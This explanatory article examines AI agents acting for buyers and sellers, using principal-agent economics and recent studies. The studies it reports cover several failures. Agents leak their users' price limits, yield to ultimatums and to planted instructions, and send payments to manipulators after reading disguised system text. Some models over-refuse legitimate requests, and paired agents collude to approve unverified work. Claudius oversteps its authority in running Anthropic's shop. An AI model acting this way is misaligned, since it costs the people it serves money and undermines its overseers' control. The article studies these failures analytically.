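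Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3 per cent of the time in the biased ones. On the general retail site, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort made the right purchase every time without any of the eight techniques, 63.3 per cent of the time with paid placement alone, and 51.7 per cent of the time with all eight. At high effort, it made the right purchase 90 per cent of the time with all eight techniques.

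When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, agents opened its page in all 60 trials, up from 45, and purchases rose from none to 48. Allouah and colleagues had found that a "Sponsored" label slightly reduces the chance that an agent chooses a product, so a good position can apparently outweigh the label's effect.

More reasoning did not help in a shop with 2,112 products, where GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort fell from 90 per cent to zero over 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Li and colleagues never let the site favour the best product, as a real shop sometimes would, so these figures probably overstate the usual damage. They are still striking because nobody had told these agents to serve anyone but the user.

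### How providers make money

OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), which cites a CNBC report that such purchases could eventually bring in revenue. OpenAI tried commissions in autumn 2025 with Instant Checkout, a feature that charged merchants a small fee on each completed sale, but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

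*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. When the ads began in February, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose ads for its AI search summaries. Microsoft uses signals from Copilot conversations to choose ads, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps.

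None of this is a commission on what an agent buys, so the £30 in the example remains hypothetical for these companies. But a provider that sells advertising and also runs a shopping agent has a reason to keep advertisers happy even if it takes no commission.

### Whether competition can discipline the bias

Ji and colleagues model a monopoly provider that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. They find that advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none if the provider sold only subscriptions, which is the usual defence of advertising. But other users lose, because the provider makes its middle plans worse. Those plans become a poorer alternative to the ad-free plan, so the provider can charge more for ad-free service without improving it. In some settings, a moderate limit on advertising leaves consumers better off overall than either a ban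 or no limit.

Users in this model know how much the advertising on each plan will reduce its value to them. That assumption is fair for a banner beside an answer, which people can see and be annoyed by, but poor for a commission that changes which flight the answer recommends.

Competition has the same weakness. In principle, rival providers would pass more and more of the £30 on to users, until the outcome matched the last row of the table. But suppose one provider charges £5 and always books flight A, while another is free and books flight B. Users can see the £5 but not the £20, so the loyal provider loses customers, much as the careful one did in the market for lemons.

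Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much users notice when a chatbot promotes sponsored products. Each of 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. Only slightly more, 26.8 per cent, did so with a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book.

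Only 22.3 per cent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. A clear "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the share choosing a sponsored book to 55.5 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book and even fewer people noticed any bias. The disclosure row in the table, where the user learns of the commission and switches, therefore looks optimistic.

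Participants who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used search. Wu and colleagues suggest that a provider may lose users in the long run if its ads annoy them, but this risk restrains providers only if the ads do annoy people.

Participants may have had little reason to be annoyed. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so. Even after learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 per cent of them changed their minds and gave up the book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others, whereas a sponsored flight that costs twice as much is harder to excuse.

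Users can easily expose some of the steering by asking the agent for a neutral comparison table before it makes a recommendation. Maier and colleagues found that this cut the share of sponsored flights from 46.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent in the ten open models, and from 53 per cent to zero in two older OpenAI models. The table lets the user compare prices, but the test included only two flights, both already visible to the agent. A table would not reveal a better flight on a page the agent never opened. To find such flights, Maier and colleagues recommend price-comparison sites, although sellers pay many of those too.

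## Bargaining with the third party

An airline that wants to influence a booking agent has to do so in advance, through the agent's provider or the web pages the agent reads, but someone buying a used car can influence the seller's agent by talking to it during the negotiation.

Suppose a seller asks an AI agent to sell her car. She would accept as little as $12,000, and the buyer would pay up to $14,000. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and splitting the $2,000 difference evenly gives a price of $13,000.

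The seller can expect a price like this partly because the buyer doesn't know how low she would go. Suppose he can make one final offer and knows only that her reservation price is somewhere between $12,000 and $14,000, with every figure equally likely. If he offers $p$, his average gain in dollars is the chance that she accepts times what he saves:

$$\frac{p - 12{,}000}{2{,}000} \times (14{,}000 - p)$$

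This is largest at $p = 13{,}000$. An offer of $12,500 would save him another $500 but would fail three times in four. If the agent tells him that the seller would take $12,000, he can offer that without risking refusal, and she receives $1,000 less.

Secrecy also prevents sales that would benefit both sides. The $13,000 offer fails whenever the seller's reservation price is higher, which is half the time. Revealing that price would save those sales, but a buyer who makes the only offer would keep the whole gain.

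Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much agents lose by revealing their users' limits in simulated refund disputes, bill negotiations and private sales. The other side followed fixed rules. Once an agent stated its user's limit, the other side offered exactly that and refused to move. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret achieved 70 per cent of the best possible gain on average. When the same agent added one sentence stating the limit, it achieved no gain. Liu then tested 17 open models, which revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model.

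Liu designed these opponents to be harsh, and notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. The $1,000 is therefore the most the car's seller would lose from the disclosure alone. If her agent reveals the limit in 40 per cent of sales, and buyers exploit it in half of those, she loses $200 a sale on average.

### Helping the wrong person

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives an example of a car sale that goes wrong in two messages. The seller is asking $15,000 and tells her agent that her minimum is $12,000, but that it must not reveal this or her eagerness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him $12,000. He then offers $11,500 in cash and mentions two other cars he is seeing that afternoon. The agent says that $11,500 works, subject to checking with the seller, and adds that she is "pretty motivated".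 At that price she would get $1,500 less than an even split and $500 less than her minimum.

A human sales agent might give in for selfish reasons. On a 5 per cent commission, she loses only $75 when the price falls by $1,500, and she may save herself a week of work. The AI agent gains nothing by giving in. Li and Shi attribute its concessions to training, which rewards a language model for pleasing whoever it is talking to. That person is ordinarily the user, but when the agent bargains for a seller, that person is the buyer, and a frank and friendly answer to the buyer's question costs the seller money.

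The tendency to defer to the speaker is called sycophancy, and it usually does harm by making a model agree with something false. In a negotiation, it also makes the agent vulnerable to ultimatums, repeated demands and flattery. Customers used such tactics to get discounts when Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. Models can also give in to direct instructions. In some of Liu's negotiations, the other side's message included an instruction to accept the offer or disclose the user's identity details, and the models complied in 5 to 57 per cent of cases.

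An agent that refuses to discuss anything would resist all this, but it would be useless for selling a car. Li and Shi therefore built PrincipalBench, published in June 2026, to test for both faults. It has 75 test cases covering six types of failure:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells the buyer the seller's minimum |
| Capitulation | It accepts $11,500 after an ultimatum |
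| Posture | It hints that the seller is in a hurry |
| Authoring | It writes the minimum into the advertisement |
| Moderation | It names other witnesses when acting for one of them |
| Sanity | It refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for her |

In each case, the agent receives a private brief and then talks to another AI model, which plays the outsider and tries to extract information or concessions. Li and Shi ran 13 models through 36 of the cases under three sets of instructions and repeated each combination five times. A program searched the transcripts for secrets, and an AI judge decided whether the agent had harmed its principal.

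Nine models, which Li and Shi call selective, harmed the principal in fewer than 20 per cent of trials. Three over-refusing models harmed the principal much more often: GPT-5-mini in 54 per cent of trials, GPT-5 in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent. GLM-4.6 fell between the two groups, at 46 per cent.

| Group | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Selective models | 14% | 12% |
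| Over-refusing models | 67% | 3% |

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the over-refusing models as the safest. The 36 cases include unusually many cooperative requests, which counts against models that refuse a lot, but the same three models also did harm at least 76 per cent of the time on 24 new cases spread more evenly over the six types. It is less clear that an outsider's presence causes the refusals, because Li and Shi did not test whether these models are just as cautious when they deal only with a user. The problem also varies between releases from the same company, since Qwen3-32B was selective and the later Qwen3.5-27B was not.

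Li's employer, Pine AI, sells agents that negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions by phone, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such products. However, the code is public, and the disappointing results for both remedies in the study do little to promote the company's products.

### Two remedies and a trade-off

The first remedy added seven rules to the agent's instructions. One was to treat the outsider as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines are bargaining tactics. Another was to keep its offers strictly better than the principal's limit, because an offer at the limit reveals it. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's harm rate from 25 to 12 per cent in one run, but they made no significant difference to the selective models as a group and made the over-refusing models worse.

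The rules also made agents suspicious of their own principals. In a separate test, the agent refused nine of 12 cooperative requests, such as drafting the principal's self-review. Labelling each message with the type of person the agent was addressing reduced refusals to three.

For the second remedy, Li and Shi trained small open models to imitate a larger one that had been given the rules. The average number of harmful trials for Qwen3-8B fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108, but a second AI judge's ratings showed almost no improvement. Repeating the training and trying several variations on it mostly reduced leaks at the expense of more refusals, or the reverse, and no version had few of both.

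Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural, and they cite Anthropic's experience as further evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that the training contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

This conclusion goes too far. The training experiments used only models with 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Anthropic's trade-off was between toughness and honesty, not between leaking and refusing. An agent can decline to reveal a minimum price and still summarise the seller's notes. In Liu's tests, a rule-based agent got the right outcome without breaching its duties in 92 per cent of cases. Liu wrote the rules with inside knowledge of how the cases were made, so they might not work elsewhere, but the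 result shows that loyalty and usefulness are compatible in at least some negotiations. Li and Shi have shown only that these two remedies did not achieve both.

### An agent that cannot give way

A seller can also use an agent to resist pressure that she could not resist herself. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the agent gets the house at that price. A buyer acting for himself could not credibly refuse to go higher.

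In the car sale, the seller could instruct her agent to accept nothing below $13,900 and make that instruction impossible to change. A buyer who knew this would pay $13,900 because the car is worth $14,000 to him. The seller would get $900 more than she would from an even split.

She may have misjudged the buyer. If he would pay at most $13,500, the sale fails and she loses what she would have gained by ordinary bargaining. Suppose she expects bargaining to bring $13,000, which is $1,000 above her reservation price. The commitment gives her $1,900 if it works and nothing if it fails, so it is worth making only if it works more than about 53 per cent of the time. If the buyer has meanwhile bound his own agent to pay no more than $12,100, no sale is possible and they lose the full $2,000 they could have shared. Schelling described the same stalemate between two people who mail binding offers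 before reading each other's letters.

The agent's instructions can also change how a competitor behaves. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for something else. Each manager tries to maximise

$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{sales revenue}$$

where the owner chooses $\alpha$. Suppose both firms make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. A manager with an $\alpha$ of 0.625 behaves as though each unit cost only $25, and so produces more. The rival manager, who knows this and expects a lower price, produces less.

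| What the managers pursue | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both pursue profit ($\alpha = 1$) | $400 | $400 |
| A's manager also pursues sales ($\alpha = 0.625$) | $450 | $225 |
| Both also pursue sales ($\alpha = 0.7$) | $288 | $288 |

Firm A's owner earns more with a manager who does not maximise profit than with one who does, so the agency cost is negative relative to a perfectly faithful agent. But B's owner can do the same, and both owners are worse off when both do. If the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, each owner prefers a manager who keeps prices high because this encourages the rival to raise prices too, and customers pay more as a result.

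All these gains depend on the other side knowing the agent's instructions. A seller who merely says that her agent cannot go below $13,900 has an incentive to secretly let it accept $13,000, and a sensible buyer will assume that she has done so. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that under standard conditions a hidden contract with an agent cannot work as a commitment. He also found exceptions, because terms that the principal adopts for another reason, such as sharing risk, may make the agent stubborn in a way that others can predict.

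### Whether software makes commitment easier

A buyer could read a program, whereas he can't inspect a human agent's resolve. Hadfield and Koh cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on games in which players submit programs that can read each other before they act. He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation is stable when both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because a player who submits a different program loses the other's cooperation. In experiments with simple programs, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) found more cooperation when the programs had more information about each other.

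A language model is much harder to read than these programs. If the seller shows the buyer a prompt that tells her agent never to go below $13,900, the buyer can't tell whether the agent is running on it. Even if it is, the prompt does not guarantee the agent's behaviour, as PrincipalBench shows, so he may as well keep pressing for a lower price. The seller can also rewrite the prompt at any time. Schelling's agent was convincing because nobody could reach the board in time, whereas consumer AI agents are designed to ask the user for approval before money changes hands.

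A marketplace could solve much of this by displaying the seller's minimum and locking it for a week, but that would in effect be a fixed price, which shops have long used without AI. Software would add more if the commitment could be conditional, such as a minimum that falls by $200 for a buyer who collects the car today. Cryptography might let outsiders verify such rules, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that existing methods bring their own security risks.

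One experiment shows what might happen if verification were possible. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had AI agents bargain over supply contracts and varied how patient they told each agent to be. A patience of 0.9 means a $100 gain is worth $90 if agreement comes one round later. Bargaining theory predicts that the more patient side gets more, so a principal might benefit from an agent more patient than the principal.

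Exaggerating patience mostly worked for sellers. When delay really cost the seller 30 per cent a round, seven of the nine models earned more on average if instructed to act as though it cost only 10 per cent. Buyers' results were less consistent. When delay really cost the buyer 10 per cent, five of the nine models did better when told that it cost more, the opposite of what the theory suggests. A principal who relied on the theory without testing the model could therefore lose money. Each agent also knew the other's stated patience for certain, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could prove its patience to the other side.

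### Paying the agent to look away

The agent and the third party may also cooperate against the principal. Suppose a buyer sends an agent to inspect the car, and the agent finds a gearbox fault that makes it worth $2,000 less. The seller offers the agent $500 to leave the fault out of the report. If the agent accepts, the agent and the seller both gain, and the buyer overpays by $2,000.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses this kind of collusion in a factory. A worker makes parts, a supervisor checks a sample and reports the faulty ones, and the owner sees only the report. If the supervisor earns a flat wage and nobody can bribe him, he has no reason to lie, and the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report. But that gives the worker a reason to bribe the supervisor for a better report. Tirole found that if bribes are possible and the owner has no other evidence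 of quality, the report becomes worthless and the owner does better not to hire a supervisor.

The buyer could try to outbid the seller. Since hiding the fault is worth up to $2,000 to the seller, the buyer would have to promise the agent at least that much for reporting it, which would use up the whole benefit of finding out. The reward would also tempt the agent to invent faults. Evidence that the seller can't influence, such as whether the car breaks down within a year, is usually better. Tirole also expected organisations to rely on impersonal rules, because a supervisor with less discretion has less to sell. He thought long relationships make collusion easier, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials around.

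Most of the secret payments Tirole had in mind were favours rather than cash. An AI agent has little use for either, so a seller who wants to bribe it would have to pay its provider, much as an airline pays a commission to a travel agency.

AI agents may keep colluding after the reward for it ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) paired agents to check each other's work. After learning that their reward had stopped, the agents still approved unverified work in most episodes. They never did so after their memories were erased. These agents were colleagues rather than a buyer and a seller, but the importance of memory fits Tirole's point about long relationships.

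### When both sides use AI agents

Companies already use AI agents to bargain with outsiders. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. If the suppliers use agents too, neither side can rely on a human to notice a mistake.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. In its larger version, 100 AI agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. An order had no value to a customer unless it included every item and feature they had asked for, such as flautas and live music.

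When the customer's agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total gain, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

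The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to make a sale. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good. But if agents do it habitually, a business gains more by replying faster than by cutting its price, and a seller's agent may accept $12,200 for the car before a buyer who would pay $13,500 has replied.

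Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals' hygiene or text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. This seems right for the customers' agents, which had nothing to gain, but the manipulative businesses had an ordinary motive for exploiting those mistakes.

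The businesses and customers were invented, and none of the agents could learn from earlier deals, as real ones might. The models are also at least a year old. Later work suggests that better models make fewer of the worst mistakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (June 2025) reported that AI agents sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals in simulated consumer sales. Liang and Xu (August 2026) studied 9,840 negotiations in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group in none.

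However, stronger models did not always get a larger share. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger of two Claude models got better prices, and Liang and Xu found something similar among OpenAI's models. But when different companies' best models negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini kept an average of 48 per cent of the gain as the seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27 per cent. With $2,000 at stake in the car sale, those shares would give prices of $12,960 and $12,540.

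Bargaining style also matters. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warmth, dominance and planning all affected results, as they do among people. Even a market designed to make such tactics pointless may not work as intended. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested an auction in which no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. One model behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, while another hardly followed it at all.

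## Instructions, limits and monitoring

Someone who tells an AI agent to sell her car for at least $12,000 has probably not decided whether the agent may accept instalments, include the winter tyres or promise to fix the gearbox. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out circumstances that could matter to the parties, and nearly every contract does. Oliver Hart developed much of the theory of such contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore in the 1980s.

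Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to AI. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, and they list several reasons people don't write one. Nobody can foresee everything, and covering a remote possibility may cost more than it is worth. Courts can't enforce a term that nobody can verify, such as "a pleasant flight". The parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. If a grocer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, neither means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the grocer must pay for rotten peas.

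A request to an AI agent is likely to have even more gaps, because the user is delegating to save time. Suppose thinking of another condition and typing it takes $1 worth of attention, and the condition would prevent a $50 loss that occurs once in 100 bookings. The condition saves 50 cents per booking on average, so the user is right to leave it out. But if the user leaves out 100 such conditions, and the losses are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one loss will occur on a given booking.

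### Filling the gaps

In Hart's theory, the owner of an asset decides what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover, so the parties do best to give ownership to the one whose decisions in those cases most affect their joint profit. If a manager's judgement matters far more to a firm than its owner's does, the best solution may be to sell her the firm, so that she works for her own profit.

An AI agent has no use for profits, so this reason for giving it control doesn't apply. It still makes sense to give each decision to whichever party has better information. For example, the agent has access to the fares on sale, but the traveller knows whether he is willing to take a flight at five in the morning.

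The right to approve an agent's choices gives a user little control without information about the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's way in practice. A traveller who must approve every booking has formal authority, but if the approval screen shows only one flight out of forty, the agent has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole also found that a principal may gain by knowing less, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. This applies better to an ambitious employee than to an AI agent, which has no obvious reason to search fewer sites because the user might reject the result.

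Human agents fill many gaps in their instructions without thinking about them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a human mover with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If the robot learned its route when the room was empty and a vase is later put in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward covers only boxes. A mover on the same terms walks round the vase because she knows that the customer could charge her for the damage or refuse to hire her again, and because she would feel guilty. Law and custom have in effect added an implied term to her contract that she should avoid such damage.

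A rule against breaking vases would not solve the general problem. If the boxes contain equipment for a trauma patient and there is no time to go round the vase, the mover should probably break it, unless it is sacred to the people she is helping. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to work out how a community would judge a new case. They were writing in 2018 about a robot with a narrow reward. A modern language model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, would probably avoid the vase, but it can still make mistakes when its instructions omit something less familiar.

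Kolt discusses a much larger gap. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, a task that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023 as a test of machine ability. The user doesn't specify which website, what to sell, how to advertise or when to report back, and doesn't mention losses. Suppose one plan is certain to turn the money into $130,000, while another has a 5 per cent chance of reaching $1 million and otherwise loses everything. The second plan is worth only $50,000 on average, but an agent that takes the request literally will choose it because the first can never reach the target.

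American agency law requires a human agent to reasonably infer what the principal wants. Kolt explains that the duty of loyalty also forbids the agent to exploit an ambiguity for their own benefit or someone else's, so the principal does not have to list every prohibition. A loyal agent would see that few people want a 95 per cent chance of losing $100,000, and might also ask the principal.

### When to ask

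Kolt notes that the law sometimes requires agents to seek clarification. He suggests training "humble" AI agents, which are uncertain about their principals' goals and so more likely to ask. But each question uses up some of the time the user was trying to save.

Let $p$ be the chance that the user would not want a purchase, $L$ the loss if the agent makes it anyway, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the user always gives the right answer, asking is worthwhile when

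$$pL > c$$

If a purchase has a 5 per cent chance of being unwanted and asking costs $2, the break-even loss is $2 ÷ 0.05 = $40. The agent should ask if a mistake would cost the user $60, and go ahead if it would cost $20.

The loss from a mistaken purchase can be much smaller than the price. A $300 hotel booking with free cancellation might take only $5 worth of trouble to undo, so the agent can make it without asking. The agent should ask before buying a non-refundable $60 train ticket, because a mistake could lose the whole fare.

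Muse's average purchase is over $200. If a mistake would waste all of that, a question that costs $2 is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 per cent, so Meta's rule of asking every time seems sensible for now. For a $10 purchase, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent.

Users sometimes approve purchases without reading the details. If they notice only half of the unwanted purchases, asking them prevents half as much loss, and the break-even loss rises from $40 to $80. Frequent questions may make this worse, because people who approve dozens of harmless purchases get used to approving without reading. The fare may also rise while the agent waits for an answer.

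But one answer may guide many purchases. An agent that learns that the user never flies before eight doesn't have to ask again. If the answer settles the same doubt about ten purchases, the break-even loss on each falls to $4.

The rule works only if the agent can estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent, it will ask only when a mistake would cost more than $200. If a mistake would cost $150, the agent will not ask, which saves the user $2 but loses them $7.50 on average.

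An agent whose aims differ from the user's might ask many questions and still avoid the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider treating an advanced AI system's willingness to seek human input as a sign that its goals match its designer's, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. They point out that merely counting the questions would not work, because the system could ask about decisions on which it already agrees with people and make the others alone.

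### How much a spending cap helps

A user who doesn't trust the agent to ask can restrict what it may do, most simply with a spending cap. Holmström studied such restrictions as the *delegation problem*, in which the principal can't use pay to influence the agent and can only choose which decisions to allow. This fits AI agents well because users have no effective way to reward them.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book trips. The ideal amount to spend on a trip, $s$, depends on information that only the agent has. The company knows only that $s$ is between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The agent's objective is always to spend $100 more than the ideal. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the actual and ideal amounts, so spending $200 too much is four times as bad as spending $100 too much.

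Without a cap, the loss is always $100^2 = 10{,}000$. With a cap of $C$, the agent still overspends by $100 whenever $s$ is below $C - 100$, and otherwise it spends exactly $C$. The average loss is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left[100^2(C-100) + \int_{C-100}^{1000}(C-s)^2\,ds\right] = \frac{1}{1000}\left[100^2(C-100) + \frac{100^3+(1000-C)^3}{3}\right]$$

To find the best cap, set the slope with respect to $C$ to zero:

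$$100^2 - (1000-C)^2 = 0$$

This gives $C = 900$. The cap then affects trips whose ideal cost is between $800 and $1,000, and the average ideal cost of those trips is also $900. With a higher cap, the agent would spend too much on average when the cap applied, and with a lower one it would spend too little.

The cap reduces the average loss from 10,000 to about 8,667, or by only 13 per cent. It makes no difference to four trips in five, on which the agent still overspends by $100. On the rest, it cuts the average loss by two-thirds, although the most expensive trips now get too little money.

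If the agent overspends by $b$, and $b$ is no more than $500, the best cap is $1000 - b$ and the loss falls by a fraction $4b/3000$. A cap therefore helps more when the agent is less trustworthy:

| Agent overspends by | Best cap | Average squared loss without a cap | Average squared loss with the best cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $950 | 2,500 | 2,333 | 7% |
| $100 | $900 | 10,000 | 8,667 | 13% |
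| $300 | $700 | 90,000 | 54,000 | 40% |
| $500 | $500 | 250,000 | 83,333 | 67% |

In the last row, the agent spends $500 on every trip. The company might as well fix the budget at $500 and ignore whatever the agent knows.

A cap is also more useful when the company knows roughly what a trip should cost. If the ideal amount for one route is between $400 and $600, and the agent would otherwise overspend by $100, the best cap is $500, which reduces the average loss by two-thirds. Separate caps for different kinds of trip can therefore work much better than a single cap for all of them.

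If the agent overspends because of a consistent error, the company can try telling it to aim $100 lower. An employee who enjoys expensive hotels might ignore this instruction, but an AI agent might follow it, which would eliminate the loss. A cap is more useful when nobody can correct the agent's tendency to overspend. Like a bonus for low fares, a cap does nothing to make the agent choose a suitable flight.

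### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many tried to make the agent misbehave.

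Claudius lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a large batch of the cubes to sell at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

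Customers also persuaded Claudius to give many discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and thought that better prompts and tools would help.

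Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and several kinds of control:

- *Better information.* Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. It also got customer records and a web browser for comparing suppliers.
- *Payment in advance.* It could send customers payment links and collect the money before ordering.
- *Human approval.* It had no way to pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.
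- *Procedures.* It had to research the price and delivery time before responding to a request for a new product.
- *An AI supervisor.* A second agent, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions.

After Cash became supervisor, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up an item's full price. Restricting one form of generosity seems to have encouraged others. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite its supervisor. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

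Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. Stress balls earned a margin of more than 40 per cent, while branded hats still sold at a heavy loss.

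It is hard to tell how much any single control contributed, because Anthropic upgraded the model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then 4.5 while it was changing the tools and opening shops in New York and London. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. No comparison shop used the new model without the new controls.

Human approval of payments restricted what Claudius bought, but it could not prevent the shop from selling hats too cheaply or making bad promises. An instruction to obey the law is also useful only if the agent knows which law applies. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law prohibits such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority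 to employ anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

Claudius could also be wrong about who was in charge. During a vote to name the AI supervisor, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". It later announced that an employee named Mihir had become chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

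Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling human agents work less well when the agent is an AI system that acts quickly, at scale and for reasons people can't easily inspect.

Kolt's argument about incentives is strong for the AI agent itself, which has no use for a bonus. He adds that an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist being switched off. But the agent's provider does respond to incentives, and can retrain the agent to change its behaviour. Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage.

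The lack of incentives also makes occasional monitoring less effective. Suppose an employee could gain $10 by cutting a corner, and her employer checks one purchase in 20 at random. A penalty of more than $200 would deter her. An AI agent that doesn't respond to penalties would keep cutting the corner, and the checks would catch only one bad purchase in 20.

Checking everything an AI agent does takes a lot of time and effort. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and Kolt notes that some decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. He quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on why it is circular to rely on people to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may make the same mistakes, as Seymour Cash did.

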